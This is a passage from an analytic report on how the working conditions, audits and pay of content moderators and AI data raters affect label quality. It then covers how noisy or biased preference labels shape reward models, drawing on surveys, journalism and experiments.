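Distress may also affect labels by changing who stays in the job. If experienced moderators leave because the work has made them ill, less experienced people replace them. The moderators who stay may be those the content bothers least, and their sense of what is severe could differ from that of the people who left or of the platform's users.

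Because these effects push judgements in different directions, a simple accuracy score could miss them. A hypothetical moderator might correctly judge 90% of violating posts and 90% of acceptable ones, in a queue where half the posts break a rule. Numbing might lower the first figure to 82% and raise the second to 98%, and constant alertness might do the reverse. Accuracy would be 90% in all three cases, but the numb moderator would miss 18% of violations and the alert one would wrongly remove 18% of acceptable posts. If most of a workforce became numb, their labels would be systematically too lenient.

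To test any of this, researchers need to measure distress and accuracy in the same people and check whether they are correlated. The surveys of moderators did not measure accuracy. DeepMind had both its raters' labels and their answers about wellbeing. Welbl and colleagues report how well the raters agreed with one another, but not whether those who felt worse labeled differently.

Two experiments came closer to testing whether distress affects people's judgment. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the study with the comments about baseball players, recorded each participant's mood, fatigue and accuracy. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) recorded mood, anxiety and decisions about images. Both compared the averages of groups that had seen different versions of the material, and neither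 reports whether the more distressed individuals made more mistakes. Lewitzka and colleagues have published their data, so someone else could check this for their experiment.

Even then, the result would be about people who felt bad for half an hour, which is very different from having PTSD for months. Meta attributed the failed Somaliland appeals to a lack of concentration due to fatigue, but people can be tired without being traumatised. Psychological harm plausibly makes labels worse in both moderation and AI, but these studies don't establish that, and the case for protecting labelers doesn't depend on it.

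### Blurred and greyscale images

Meta lets moderators blur images or view them without colour. Blurring hides details such as wounds and faces, and colour tends to make images more emotionally arousing, so either change might make the images less distressing. But moderators may need those details to make a decision.

*But Who Protects the Moderators?* (Dang, Riedl and Lease, 2018) describes an experiment designed to find out how little of an image a person needs to see to moderate it. Of six groups, one would see unblurred images and two would see images with a lighter or heavier fixed blur. The other three would start with the heavier blur and could remove it by clicking on part of the image, hovering over it or moving a slider. A later trial with people acting as moderators used the same six conditions. Lewitzka and colleagues recount that participants with the slider ended in a better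 mood than those who saw unblurred images. A fixed blur made no clear difference, so being able to control the blur may have mattered more than the blur itself.

In another trial, working moderators reviewed ordinary images for two weeks, then greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two. Their positive feelings rose with greyscale images and fell with blurred ones, which they found frustrating. Negative feelings did not change in either group. Park and colleagues report that the changes did not harm the moderators' performance. Since everyone saw the ordinary images first and knew when the format changed, the improvement with greyscale may have come from the moderators expecting it to help, or from something else that differed between the two-week periods.

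In their first study, Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 online participants to see 32 images in full colour, in greyscale or blurred. Most of the images were disturbing, and participants decided whether each one broke rules modelled on Facebook's. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever they involuntarily remembered one of the images. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and neither greyscale nor blurring reduced the number of unwanted memories. Participants who saw blurred images said they tried hard to imagine the missing details, which might explain why blurring didn't help.

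In the second study, 365 people chose their own format. Seventy percent chose unaltered images, and half of those said they did so to judge accurately. The 110 who chose greyscale or blur fared no better than the rest, and found their unwanted memories somewhat more distressing. This may only be because more sensitive people chose the milder formats. Of those who chose greyscale, 68% still said it made the images less upsetting. A platform that evaluated greyscale by asking moderators whether they liked it could easily conclude that it worked.

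The three groups in the first study correctly identified, on average, between 13.4 and 13.6 of 14 clear violations, and the second study's figures were similar. These results don't establish that blurring is harmless to accuracy, because Lewitzka and colleagues had picked images that people could recognise in every format, and they excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong. In the first study they also excluded anyone who flagged even one of eight harmless images, so a participant who mistook a blurred image of a sleeping person for a corpse would have been left out of the comparison. The researchers describe their accuracy check as exploratory.

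Participants saw 32 still images without time pressure, and only about 6% of them had any experience of moderation. The studies are good evidence that a fixed blur or greyscale filter does little for newcomers in the first half hour. They are weaker evidence about someone who has watched violent videos for a year, or about a blur that people can adjust image by image.

### Softened hate speech

Blurring can't help with text, because the harm comes from the meaning. Park and colleagues built HateBuffer, which covers the name of the targeted group and uses a language model to replace offensive phrases with milder ones. In the full version, a moderator can click to see the original.

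Researchers divided 80 people in South Korea, 11 of whom had moderated online communities, into four groups of 20. Each person judged 100 news comments, half of them hateful. The mood score is the balance of positive and negative feelings, from −24 to +24. The number of harmless comments deleted is calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall figures.

| What the group saw | Average change in mood | Rated severity of hateful comments (1–5) | Hateful comments deleted, of 50 | Harmless comments deleted, of 50 | Minutes taken |
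|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | −10 | 3.94 | 31 | 2 | 18 |
| Target hidden | −8 | 3.56 | 27 | 2 | 18 |
| Offensive phrases softened | −10 | 3.66 | 33.5 | 3.5 | 26 |
| Both, with the option to reveal | −11 | 3.58 | 35.5 | 6.5 | 25 |

In the HateBuffer study, mood fell sharply and fatigue rose in every group, with no significant difference between groups. With 20 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, so HateBuffer may still have a modest benefit. But the group with the full version did slightly worse than the group that read the original comments, and a real benefit would not usually produce that result. People who saw softened phrases also spent about 40% longer on the task, which may have cancelled out some of the relief.

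In interviews, participants were much more positive. Some said the softened text gave them time to prepare or kept them from absorbing the commenters' prejudices, and three-quarters of the group that saw only softened phrases agreed that it had protected their wellbeing. As with greyscale, people felt protected although their mood scores showed no protection. The mood questionnaire may have missed some protection, because it wouldn't detect whether someone had begun to share a commenter's views. Detecting that would require measuring attitudes before and after, ideally over weeks.

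Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in all four groups, and Park and colleagues conclude that HateBuffer did not compromise it. They also cite the slightly higher recall of the groups that saw softened phrases, but the differences in recall were not statistically significant. People with the full version deleted about three times as many harmless comments as those who read the originals, so they may have been more willing to delete comments in general. Accuracy stayed the same because the extra correct deletions and the extra wrong ones were nearly equal in number.

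For AI training, the lower severity ratings may matter more than accuracy. People who saw altered comments rated the hateful ones about a third of a point less severe on a five-point scale. If a developer collected severity ratings through a tool like this and attached them to the original text, the labels would systematically understate how hateful that text was. The developer could measure the shift by leaving a random sample of items unaltered.

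### Pleasant breaks and resilience training

Other interventions try to help the people viewing the material without changing the material itself. Park and colleagues describe two experiments that showed people pleasant images during breaks. Videos of landscapes and baby animals reduced negative feelings among people labeling footage of car accidents. Similar pictures did not help people moderating racist and sexist text, and moderators with more than two years' experience reported more stress after seeing them.

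The vendor TaskUs developed a training programme in coping skills, which moderators attend during paid time. An early version appeared to keep burnout and secondary trauma (trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering) from worsening between a moderator's second week and third month. Researchers at TaskUs then studied a revised version over a longer period in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 311 moderators within three months of joining and again after five to ten months, but only 131 also completed a survey after 11 to 16 months.

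Among those 131, the average secondary trauma score rose from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, and average burnout rose from 16.9 to 18.0 on a similar scale. Only the rise in burnout was statistically significant, and average burnout stayed in the low range. Both changes were small and almost the same size, but Savio and colleagues treat the secondary trauma result as stability and as a sign that the programme protects people.

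The study had no control group, so nobody knows what would have happened without the training. TaskUs screens applicants for psychological resilience, so its moderators might have held steady anyway. Moderators who were struggling may also have dropped out. The published averages imply that the 180 moderators without a third survey started with an average secondary trauma score of about 21.8, higher than the 20.2 of those who stayed. But some of the 180 had joined too late to reach the third survey, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart from those who had quit or stopped answering.

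Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to deny some moderators the training just to create a comparison group. That is a fair objection to withholding it for 18 months, but a vendor introducing a new programme could start it at different sites a few months apart, in random order, and compare the sites that have started with those that haven't yet.

The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the training improved anyone's decisions. A vendor is well placed to find out, because it can audit the work of the same people whose health it surveys. TaskUs promised participants that their answers would not affect their performance scores and that nobody outside the research team would see individual data. That promise is sensible, since the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who worried about the confidentiality of their company's wellbeing service were also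 more distressed. Independent researchers could receive the audit and health records under code numbers and link them without giving the employer anyone's health data.

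## Worker testimony and investigations of outsourced labeling

Vendors seldom publish their contracts with platforms and AI developers, so most evidence of how those contracts affect labels comes from labelers, leaked instructions and court cases. These sources can show how a time limit or an accuracy target changes a decision, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

### From a contract to seconds per item

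Suppose an AI developer orders 100,000 safety labels a week at 97% accuracy. The vendor assigns 100 raters, who each spend 35 hours a week labeling. Together they work 3,500 hours, or 126 seconds per label. The vendor could give raters more time per label by hiring more of them, but unless the developer pays more, the extra wages come out of the vendor's profit.

To measure accuracy, a senior reviewer checks 50 of each rater's labels every week. A rater can disagree with the reviewer on one label and pass with 98%, but a second disagreement lowers the score to 96%, which fails. Because the sample is so small, a rater who matches the reviewer on 97% of all labels would still fail in about 44% of weeks. Raters who could lose work over a failed audit therefore have good reason to aim well above the target, for example by learning the reviewer's habits.

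Real targets can be just as strict. Facebook reportedly set its vendor Cognizant a target of 98%. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, cites a Texas rater at GlobalLogic, a Google vendor, who described a target of 97%. The rater said the guidelines, a set of Google Docs, didn't cover the range of AI answers that came up each day.

### Predicting the auditor

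Suppose the guideline in this project forbids instructions for entering a building without permission. A user says they are locked out of their own flat and asks how to open the door with a hairpin, and the chatbot explains. The client wrote the rule with burglars in mind and would accept this answer, but the guideline doesn't mention tenants.

At first, 60% of raters call the answer acceptable and 40% call it harmful. The auditor calls it harmful, perhaps because the client complains more about missed harms than about excessive caution. Raters who chose "acceptable" lose points and learn to mark anything about locks as harmful. If the auditor had been more lenient, they would have learned to mark such answers as acceptable.

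| | Before audits | After audits by a strict auditor | After audits by a lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who call the answer harmful | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Chance that two raters agree | 52% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Labels that match what the client meant | 60% | 5% | 95% |

Both auditors raise agreement by the same amount, although one makes the labels much better and the other makes nearly all of them wrong. A client who looked only at agreement and audit scores couldn't tell which auditor they had. If the client had never thought about tenants, there would be no intended answer to compare the labels with. The client could still have learned from the early 60–40 split that the guideline had a gap, but the audits remove that warning too.

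A former rater at Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the projects were subjective, but "they like to say it is objective". The rater was an expert in business, and a reviewer who wasn't one marked down their work. An appeal might have shown that the reviewer was wrong, but managers often discouraged appeals because of the labor involved and advised raters to submit more good work to raise their average.

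This testimony shows that raters have an incentive to copy their auditor, but not how much their labels change as a result. A vendor could measure this by randomly assigning raters to auditors and checking how far their labels on ambiguous items drift towards their auditor's.

### The survey of US data workers

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and they had typically been with their current employer for a year.

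Vendors required 69% of the respondents to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of this group thought the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker who checked YouTube videos for rule violations said that workers were paid for no more than five minutes per video, even if it lasted three hours. Spending ten minutes on a video would halve the worker's hourly rate. The label would not show how much of the video the worker had watched.

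More than 60% of respondents skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because they had too little time, and a third did so frequently every week. This may be the responsible choice for an individual worker, but across a project it could leave the longest and hardest items to the people most willing to rush them.

Haste probably adds mostly random error, but some payment rules could push labels in one direction. A former Outlier worker described tasks in which raters had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and earned nothing if they failed. A rater with five minutes left has a strong reason to report a borderline answer as misbehavior. If many raters did this, the data would make the model look less safe than it was.

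Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. 15% rated their training as highly effective. A fact checker in Florida complained that the instructions had been revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. The complaint fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement.

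The study's headline finding on training is that vendors regularly give 87% of respondents tasks for which they lack adequate training, but "regularly" includes people who said this happened about once a month. Forty-six percent said it happened several times a week or more. The published answers add up to 83% rather than 87%, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

A bigger problem is that the respondents may not be typical of data workers. The researchers tested the survey on union members and then circulated it on social media and through worker networks, where people with complaints were probably more likely to see it and respond. Among respondents, 45% had no other job. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes research on European data workers in which only about 8% depended completely on the work as their main income, and those people had the worst conditions. The measures and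 labor markets differ, but the gap suggests that the US survey may have reached an unusually dependent group.

The survey therefore can't establish an industry-wide rate. Outlier alone has 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should big tech know what you’re working on?* (2026), which also reports that the privacy group noyb is filing complaints about how the platform tracks them. But well over 100 people described unclear metrics, which a few bad managers at one vendor are unlikely to explain. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), which looks at the clients who commission data work, also argues that common practices undermine data quality.

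### Labelers in Kenya and elsewhere

For the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany investigated their workplaces with their colleagues and published the results as reports, films and comics. A video from Brazil describes strict control of time and quality under rules workers can't see, and a film by a Syrian student shows how little training annotators get. Workers may tell colleagues things they would keep from an outside researcher, especially if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. The project openly aims to change working conditions and doesn't try to interview a representative sample.

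In Kenya, the vendor Sama has supplied workers for both content moderation and AI training. Hellerstein (2023) reported in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that Sama provided the bulk of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Sama's workers also labeled toxic text for OpenAI. A weakness in how such a vendor trains or audits its workers could therefore affect both a platform's decisions and a model's training data.

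Secrecy makes such weaknesses harder to find. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes a workforce managed largely by opaque algorithms, in which Kenya's Data Labelers Association is campaigning for better pay and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. The agreements serve a legitimate purpose in protecting clients' unreleased products, but they can also stop a rater from showing a confusing guideline to anyone outside the project who might recognise the problem.

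Claims about pay are the most sharply disputed. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report, states that Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, pays about one US cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI told AFP that it offers at least the minimum wage in the countries where it operates and makes its pay bands clear. It also said it warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them stop a task at any time.

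Both statements about pay could be true if Scale AI calculates the hourly rate from its own estimate of how long a task takes. If it estimates ten seconds, a one-cent task pays $3.60 an hour, but a worker who needs an hour to finish it earns only one cent for that hour. Records of actual task times would resolve the question, and Scale AI may well have them.

These accounts are also less independent than they look. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan labeler in Colombia, spoke to AFP and made a film for the Data Workers' Inquiry. Michael Geoffrey Asia, the main figure in Koebler's article, also wrote a report for the Inquiry. He is secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, whose vice-president is AFP's main Kenyan source. Reporters can find people who organise campaigns more easily than labelers who have no complaints. The workers' descriptions of particular rules and payments can still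 be accurate.

### Google's raters and subjects they don't know

Leaked instructions show what a company told raters to do more reliably than recollections do. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a 2023 Bloomberg investigation of Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. According to Google's documents, raters in one task received a question, an AI answer and some AI-generated sentences with their sources, along with a warning that the AI text might misrepresent the evidence. Workers said they sometimes had as little as three minutes to respond.

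In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on new guidance for GlobalLogic's raters. Raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked essential expertise, such as coding or math. The new guidance read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their field. They could still skip prompts with large parts missing, or harmful content for which they hadn't signed a consent form.

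Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work.

Google has a point, since raters can judge how well an answer is organised without medical training. The risk depends on how the developer uses the rater's note. For example, a chatbot might recommend ten times the safe dose of a drug in a clear, well-formatted answer. A rater who knows nothing about the drug gives the answer high marks for presentation and notes their ignorance. This is harmless if the developer keeps the note and uses the rating only to assess presentation. If the developer averages the rating into an overall quality score, the high marks raise a dangerous answer's score. More raters without medical training wouldn't fix this, because they would probably all like the formatting.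 The reporting doesn't reveal how Google handled the notes.

Google's statement about its algorithms doesn't remove the problem either, because ratings that only measure a system can still lead its developers to overestimate how well it answers medical questions.

### Spam and chatbots

Some labelers don't try to do the task. They click at random, copy earlier answers or claim qualifications they don't have. Vendors have little reason to publish how often this happens. One of the few public figures comes from DICES, which excluded 15% of one group of raters. The researchers could spot suspicious patterns because each rater in that group had judged hundreds of conversations. With only a few labels from each person, it is much harder to tell a careless rater from an unusual one.

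Vendors' defences against spam can lock out honest raters. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform MTurk, said that platforms explain little about suspensions because they don't want to help scammers. An Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged breach of community guidelines, received what looked like a template reply, and got back in only because a manager intervened. The worker suspected an automated flag.

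This closely resembles what happens to users whose accounts a platform wrongly removes. It may also affect labels, because a rater who doesn't know what triggers a suspension has another reason to avoid unusual answers, including correct ones.

Chatbots have since made low-effort work harder to recognise. In a 2023 experiment, an estimated 33–46% of crowd workers used AI to complete a writing task, according to Geeks Around Globe. That estimate is now dated, and there seems to be no comparable recent figure for commercial labeling projects. Today's rate could be higher because chatbots are better and more familiar, or lower where vendors check for their use. A chatbot saves a rater more effort in writing a paragraph than in choosing between two answers, but professional raters now write many prompts too.

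Agreement rates wouldn't reveal that raters were using a chatbot, and could even rise because of it. Suppose two people who do the work themselves agree on 65% of pairs, and a chatbot agrees with a person at the same rate. If 40% of raters gave every pair to that chatbot, and it always gave the same answer to the same pair, overall agreement would rise from 65% to about 71%, even though some of the human preferences the developer paid for would actually come from another model.

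### The Barcelona layoffs

Telus, which employs raters for Google in the United States, also moderated content for Meta in Barcelona from 2018, in Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese. In 2025 Meta ended the contract and Telus's local company laid off 2,062 people, as The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports. The main unions accepted the terms, but a smaller union, FIST, sued to have the dismissals cancelled and the staff rehired.

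FIST says the layoffs were retaliation. According to Catalan News' *Catalan High Court hears case over mass layoffs of Meta contractors* (2026), the union counts more than 1,200 claims pending before the dismissals, some over psychological injury and others over lower pay for moderators working in southern European languages. It alleges that Telus moved equivalent work to Austria, Germany and Slovakia to escape the litigation. Lawyers for Meta and Telus told the court that the layoffs were made for economic reasons, and Meta's lawyer called the company's relationship with the vendor "purely commercial".

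The court heard the case in September 2026 but has not ruled. Solé Altimira (2026), in *La Justicia exige a Meta el contrato con la empresa*, reported on 20 November that the judges were waiting for Meta's agreements with the vendor before ruling. They want the complete contract in translation, according to Barna News' *Court seeks Meta contract after Barcelona job cuts* (2026), which summarises the same report. If the contract became public, it might show directly what Meta required of the vendor, which outsiders have had to infer from testimony.

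Former moderators also say that nobody told them what their work was for. infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) presents them as people sacrificed to train AI without knowing it. El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026) adds that they worked in strict secrecy and believed they were tracking fake news. The two articles appeared within a week of each other and describe the work in almost the same words, so they may well have a common origin. Meta had publicly disclosed the practice by late 2024, but that doesn't show that a vendor's employees heard about it.

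Moderators might decide differently if they knew how their decisions were used. A moderator who thinks a decision affects only one post may remove a doubtful post to be safe. If the decision also trains a classifier, it could lead to the removal of thousands of similar posts. A moderator who knew this might ask for a way to mark a case as uncertain.

None of this reporting measures how losing 2,062 moderators affected consistency. Experienced teams develop shared conventions for cases the guideline doesn't cover, and they write few of them down. Replacements who have only the guideline would probably disagree with one another more at first, particularly about local slang and politics. But new moderators who train together may agree more than a long-established team does, and some of the old conventions may have been wrong. Meta could test this by mixing a random sample of Barcelona's old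 cases into the new sites' queues and having specialists judge the cases where the old and new decisions differ.

The question is harder to answer because Meta is also replacing moderators with AI. Meta employees say this has led to mistakes in assessing and removing posts, according to *Meta*, a HuffPost Greece article by Ζώταλη (2026). Even if they are right, the mistakes could come from the software, the loss of people who would have caught them, or both. Models that learned from past decisions may also have absorbed the conventions of the moderators who left, and fewer people remain who can explain those conventions.

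Rating work loses experienced people more gradually. Only 21% of respondents to the US survey had been with their employer for more than three years. A project can therefore still be using the same guideline after most of the people who remember why its exceptions exist have left.

### The market for expert raters

As models improve, developers need people who can judge specialised answers. Outlier has listed work for biologists, programmers and speakers of less common languages at $30 to $50 an hour, according to Dawn. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for work that AI developers outsource through platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1. The workers include lawyers, investment bankers, programmers and journalists.

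That is ten times the median wage in the US survey, but expert raters describe much of the same insecurity. Bianet calls even the most elite raters expendable. A rater with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the vendor recruited biology specialists but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. The rater said people lost their jobs whether or not they had done well. Half a dozen people who had worked for GlobalLogic, including an academic who helped train Gemini, gave The Christian Science Monitor a similarly disheartening account. These accounts come from a few people, and satisfied experts have less reason to contact a reporter.

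Advertised rates may also overstate what experts earn. On some Outlier projects, tasks expired after a set time, such as an hour, and raters were paid nothing for those they hadn't finished. An expert on $50 an hour who finishes three one-hour tasks and runs out of time on a fourth earns $150 for four hours' work, or $37.50 an hour. Raters who run out of time are also likely to be the ones who check answers most carefully.

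Experts should still produce better labels when the main problem is lack of knowledge, as with the drug dose. They may help less when the guideline is open to interpretation, as the rubric was for the three psychiatrists. The benefit also depends on who audits the experts' work. A developer that pays a lawyer $150 an hour gains little if a reviewer without legal training can mark the lawyer's answers wrong and the lawyer learns to give the answers that reviewer expects.

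## Theory and experiments on what flawed labels do to a model

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a user's question, one short and correct, the other long and weak. Of the raters who read both carefully, 65% prefer the short one, but 30% of the labels come from raters who don't read the answers. What the reward model learns depends on how those raters choose.

If they click at random, half of their labels go to the short answer, and its total share is

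0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.605

or 60.5%. If they always pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, the short answer gets none of their labels, and its share is

0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.455

or 45.5%. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these shares into scores. With careful labels alone, the reward model would score the short answer 0.62 higher than the long one. The coin flips reduce that lead to 0.43, which understates the difference but keeps the right answer in front. The habit of picking the longer answer puts the long one ahead by 0.18.

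Collecting more labels would reduce the harm from random labels but increase the harm from labels that automatically favor the longer answer. With 100 labels on this pair, the short answer would win a majority about 98% of the time even if some labels were random. If 30% of labels automatically went to the longer answer instead, the short answer would win by luck about 16% of the time with 100 labels, but only 0.2% of the time with 1,000.

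Labels chosen by coin flip never reverse a true majority on average, however many there are. Labels that reflect a shared habit of favoring the minority answer can reverse it, and it takes fewer of them when the call is close. A 65% majority is reversed once such labels make up 23% of the total, and a 55% majority once they make up 9%.

Most pairs get only a few labels, so a reward model has to combine evidence from similar pairs. Random clicks are unrelated to the text of the answers, so with enough data they leave no pattern to learn. But length is easy to detect, so if raters habitually favor longer answers, the reward model can learn that preference as a general rule and apply it to prompts that no rater ever saw.

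### Training on noisy labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested a high level of random error. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of the large model's comparisons. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt, and the large model scored those picks.

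In the clean runs, the answer with the higher true score always won the comparison. In the noisy runs, the researchers drew each winner at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. In both sets of runs, quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the clean runs and about 95% to 96% in the noisy ones.

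This growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. Wasted labels therefore do little harm in a large dataset. In the example above, a developer would need about twice as many labels to make up for the 30% that are random, but halving a dataset of 100,000 comparisons lowers the square root of the logarithm by only about 3%.

The experiment is reassuring about random error, but less so than the 33.6% figure suggests. Drawing winners from the Bradley–Terry probabilities mostly changes labels on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label does little harm, but a rater who clicks without reading can also choose a terrible answer over an excellent one. The good fit shows that the curve kept its shape, though noise may still have lowered it. Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences to future work.

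Noise-tolerant training methods often build the expected noise into the formula. If a share s of the labels are coin flips, then

observed share = (1 − s) × true share + s / 2

With s at 0.30, correcting an observed share of 60.5% gives a true share of 65%, so a developer who knows the noise rate can recover the careful raters' view. If the developer mistakes the preference for length for random clicking and applies the same correction to the 45.5% it caused, the result is 43.6%, which is further from the truth. The correction subtracts random clicks that never happened and leaves the bias to be counted as real preference.

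### One score for people who want different things

A reward model is trained without information about who gave each label or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, called this missing information "hidden context". They proved that the standard training method, given unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs of answers, produces scores that rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is, in effect, its average chance of being preferred to another answer.

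In an invented example, a user asks how to use a chainsaw. Answer A gives instructions, answer B gives the same instructions with safety warnings, and answer C refuses. Sixty of 100 raters find warnings tedious and rank the answers A, B, C. The other forty are cautious and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: instructions only | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
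| B: instructions with warnings | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40. That may be a sensible compromise, since every rater puts B first or second. But B wins only because the developer included the refusal, which no rater ranked first. Without the refusal, A would have won. So the developer influences what the chatbot learns by choosing which answers raters compare, even if the raters' views never change.

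Raters can also gain by lying, a known weakness of the Borda count. If the sixty who like A claimed to prefer the refusal to the warnings, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%.

Another problem is that comparisons record which answer people prefer, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users would gain 1 point from some other advice and 20% would gain 10 points from hearing about the grant, mentioning the grant is worth 2 points per user on average and the other advice only 0.8. But the other advice wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model would score it about 1.4 higher.

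Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They add that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous too. The ranking does match average benefit, however, if the hidden influences add the same spread of random variation to every answer. Carelessness roughly meets this condition if it affects all answers alike, but not if it mainly affects long or technical ones.

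Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a test with real preference data, published by Anthropic, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness model. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt. The model trained on both sets recognised the more helpful answer 68.2% of the time and preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the jailbreaks.

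The researchers' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters, or their instructions, conflict. When the researchers judged answers by the bottom of the range, one version preferred the harmful answer for only 13.4% of the jailbreaks, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. When they used the average score, the same version preferred the harmful answer for 32.1%, which was worse than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from using the bottom of the range. Developers could use this method without recording which guideline each rater had followed. However, the experiment tested the reward models only on prepared pairs of answers and did not use them to train chatbots.

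### Different raters, different ways of combining labels

A developer may lose useful information by asking raters to pick a single winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. One answer might give 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not.

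For 79% of the prompts, more than one answer had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three participants accepted it. Chua and colleagues call the extra answers a hidden consensus that a single-winner method would discard. But participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 81% of prompts would have had more than one answer with majority support. The 79% figure therefore shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that they agree on which ones.

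The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For example, some accepted a second reading of a village proverb because it treated the saying as a gentle invitation instead of an insult. Even so, a reward model would not necessarily discard that reading. If people liked two answers almost equally, the model would give them similar scores, and the chatbot would mostly stop giving the lower-scoring one only if it were strongly optimised for the top score. Chua and colleagues did not train a model, so they couldn't observe this.

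In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and other qualities. The researchers then trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different selections of the ratings. They mostly used direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model.

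Models differed slightly but consistently depending on who gave the ratings they were trained on. Those trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white raters' ratings scored almost 5 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. These effects did not carry over from one measure to the other.

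The experiment shows that a systematic difference between groups of raters can persist through training and affect the answers of several different models. It doesn't show that some groups give better feedback, because another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it has its own standard of what counts as toxic or emotionally aware. A group whose standard is closer to GPT-4o-mini's will appear to produce a better model.

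How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Compared with the untrained models, toxicity scores fell by 0.242 when the researchers kept every rating and by 0.229 when they averaged the ratings of each answer. Scores fell by 0.158 with a majority vote, 0.146 with only the first person's rating, and 0.039 with only the answers on which everyone agreed.

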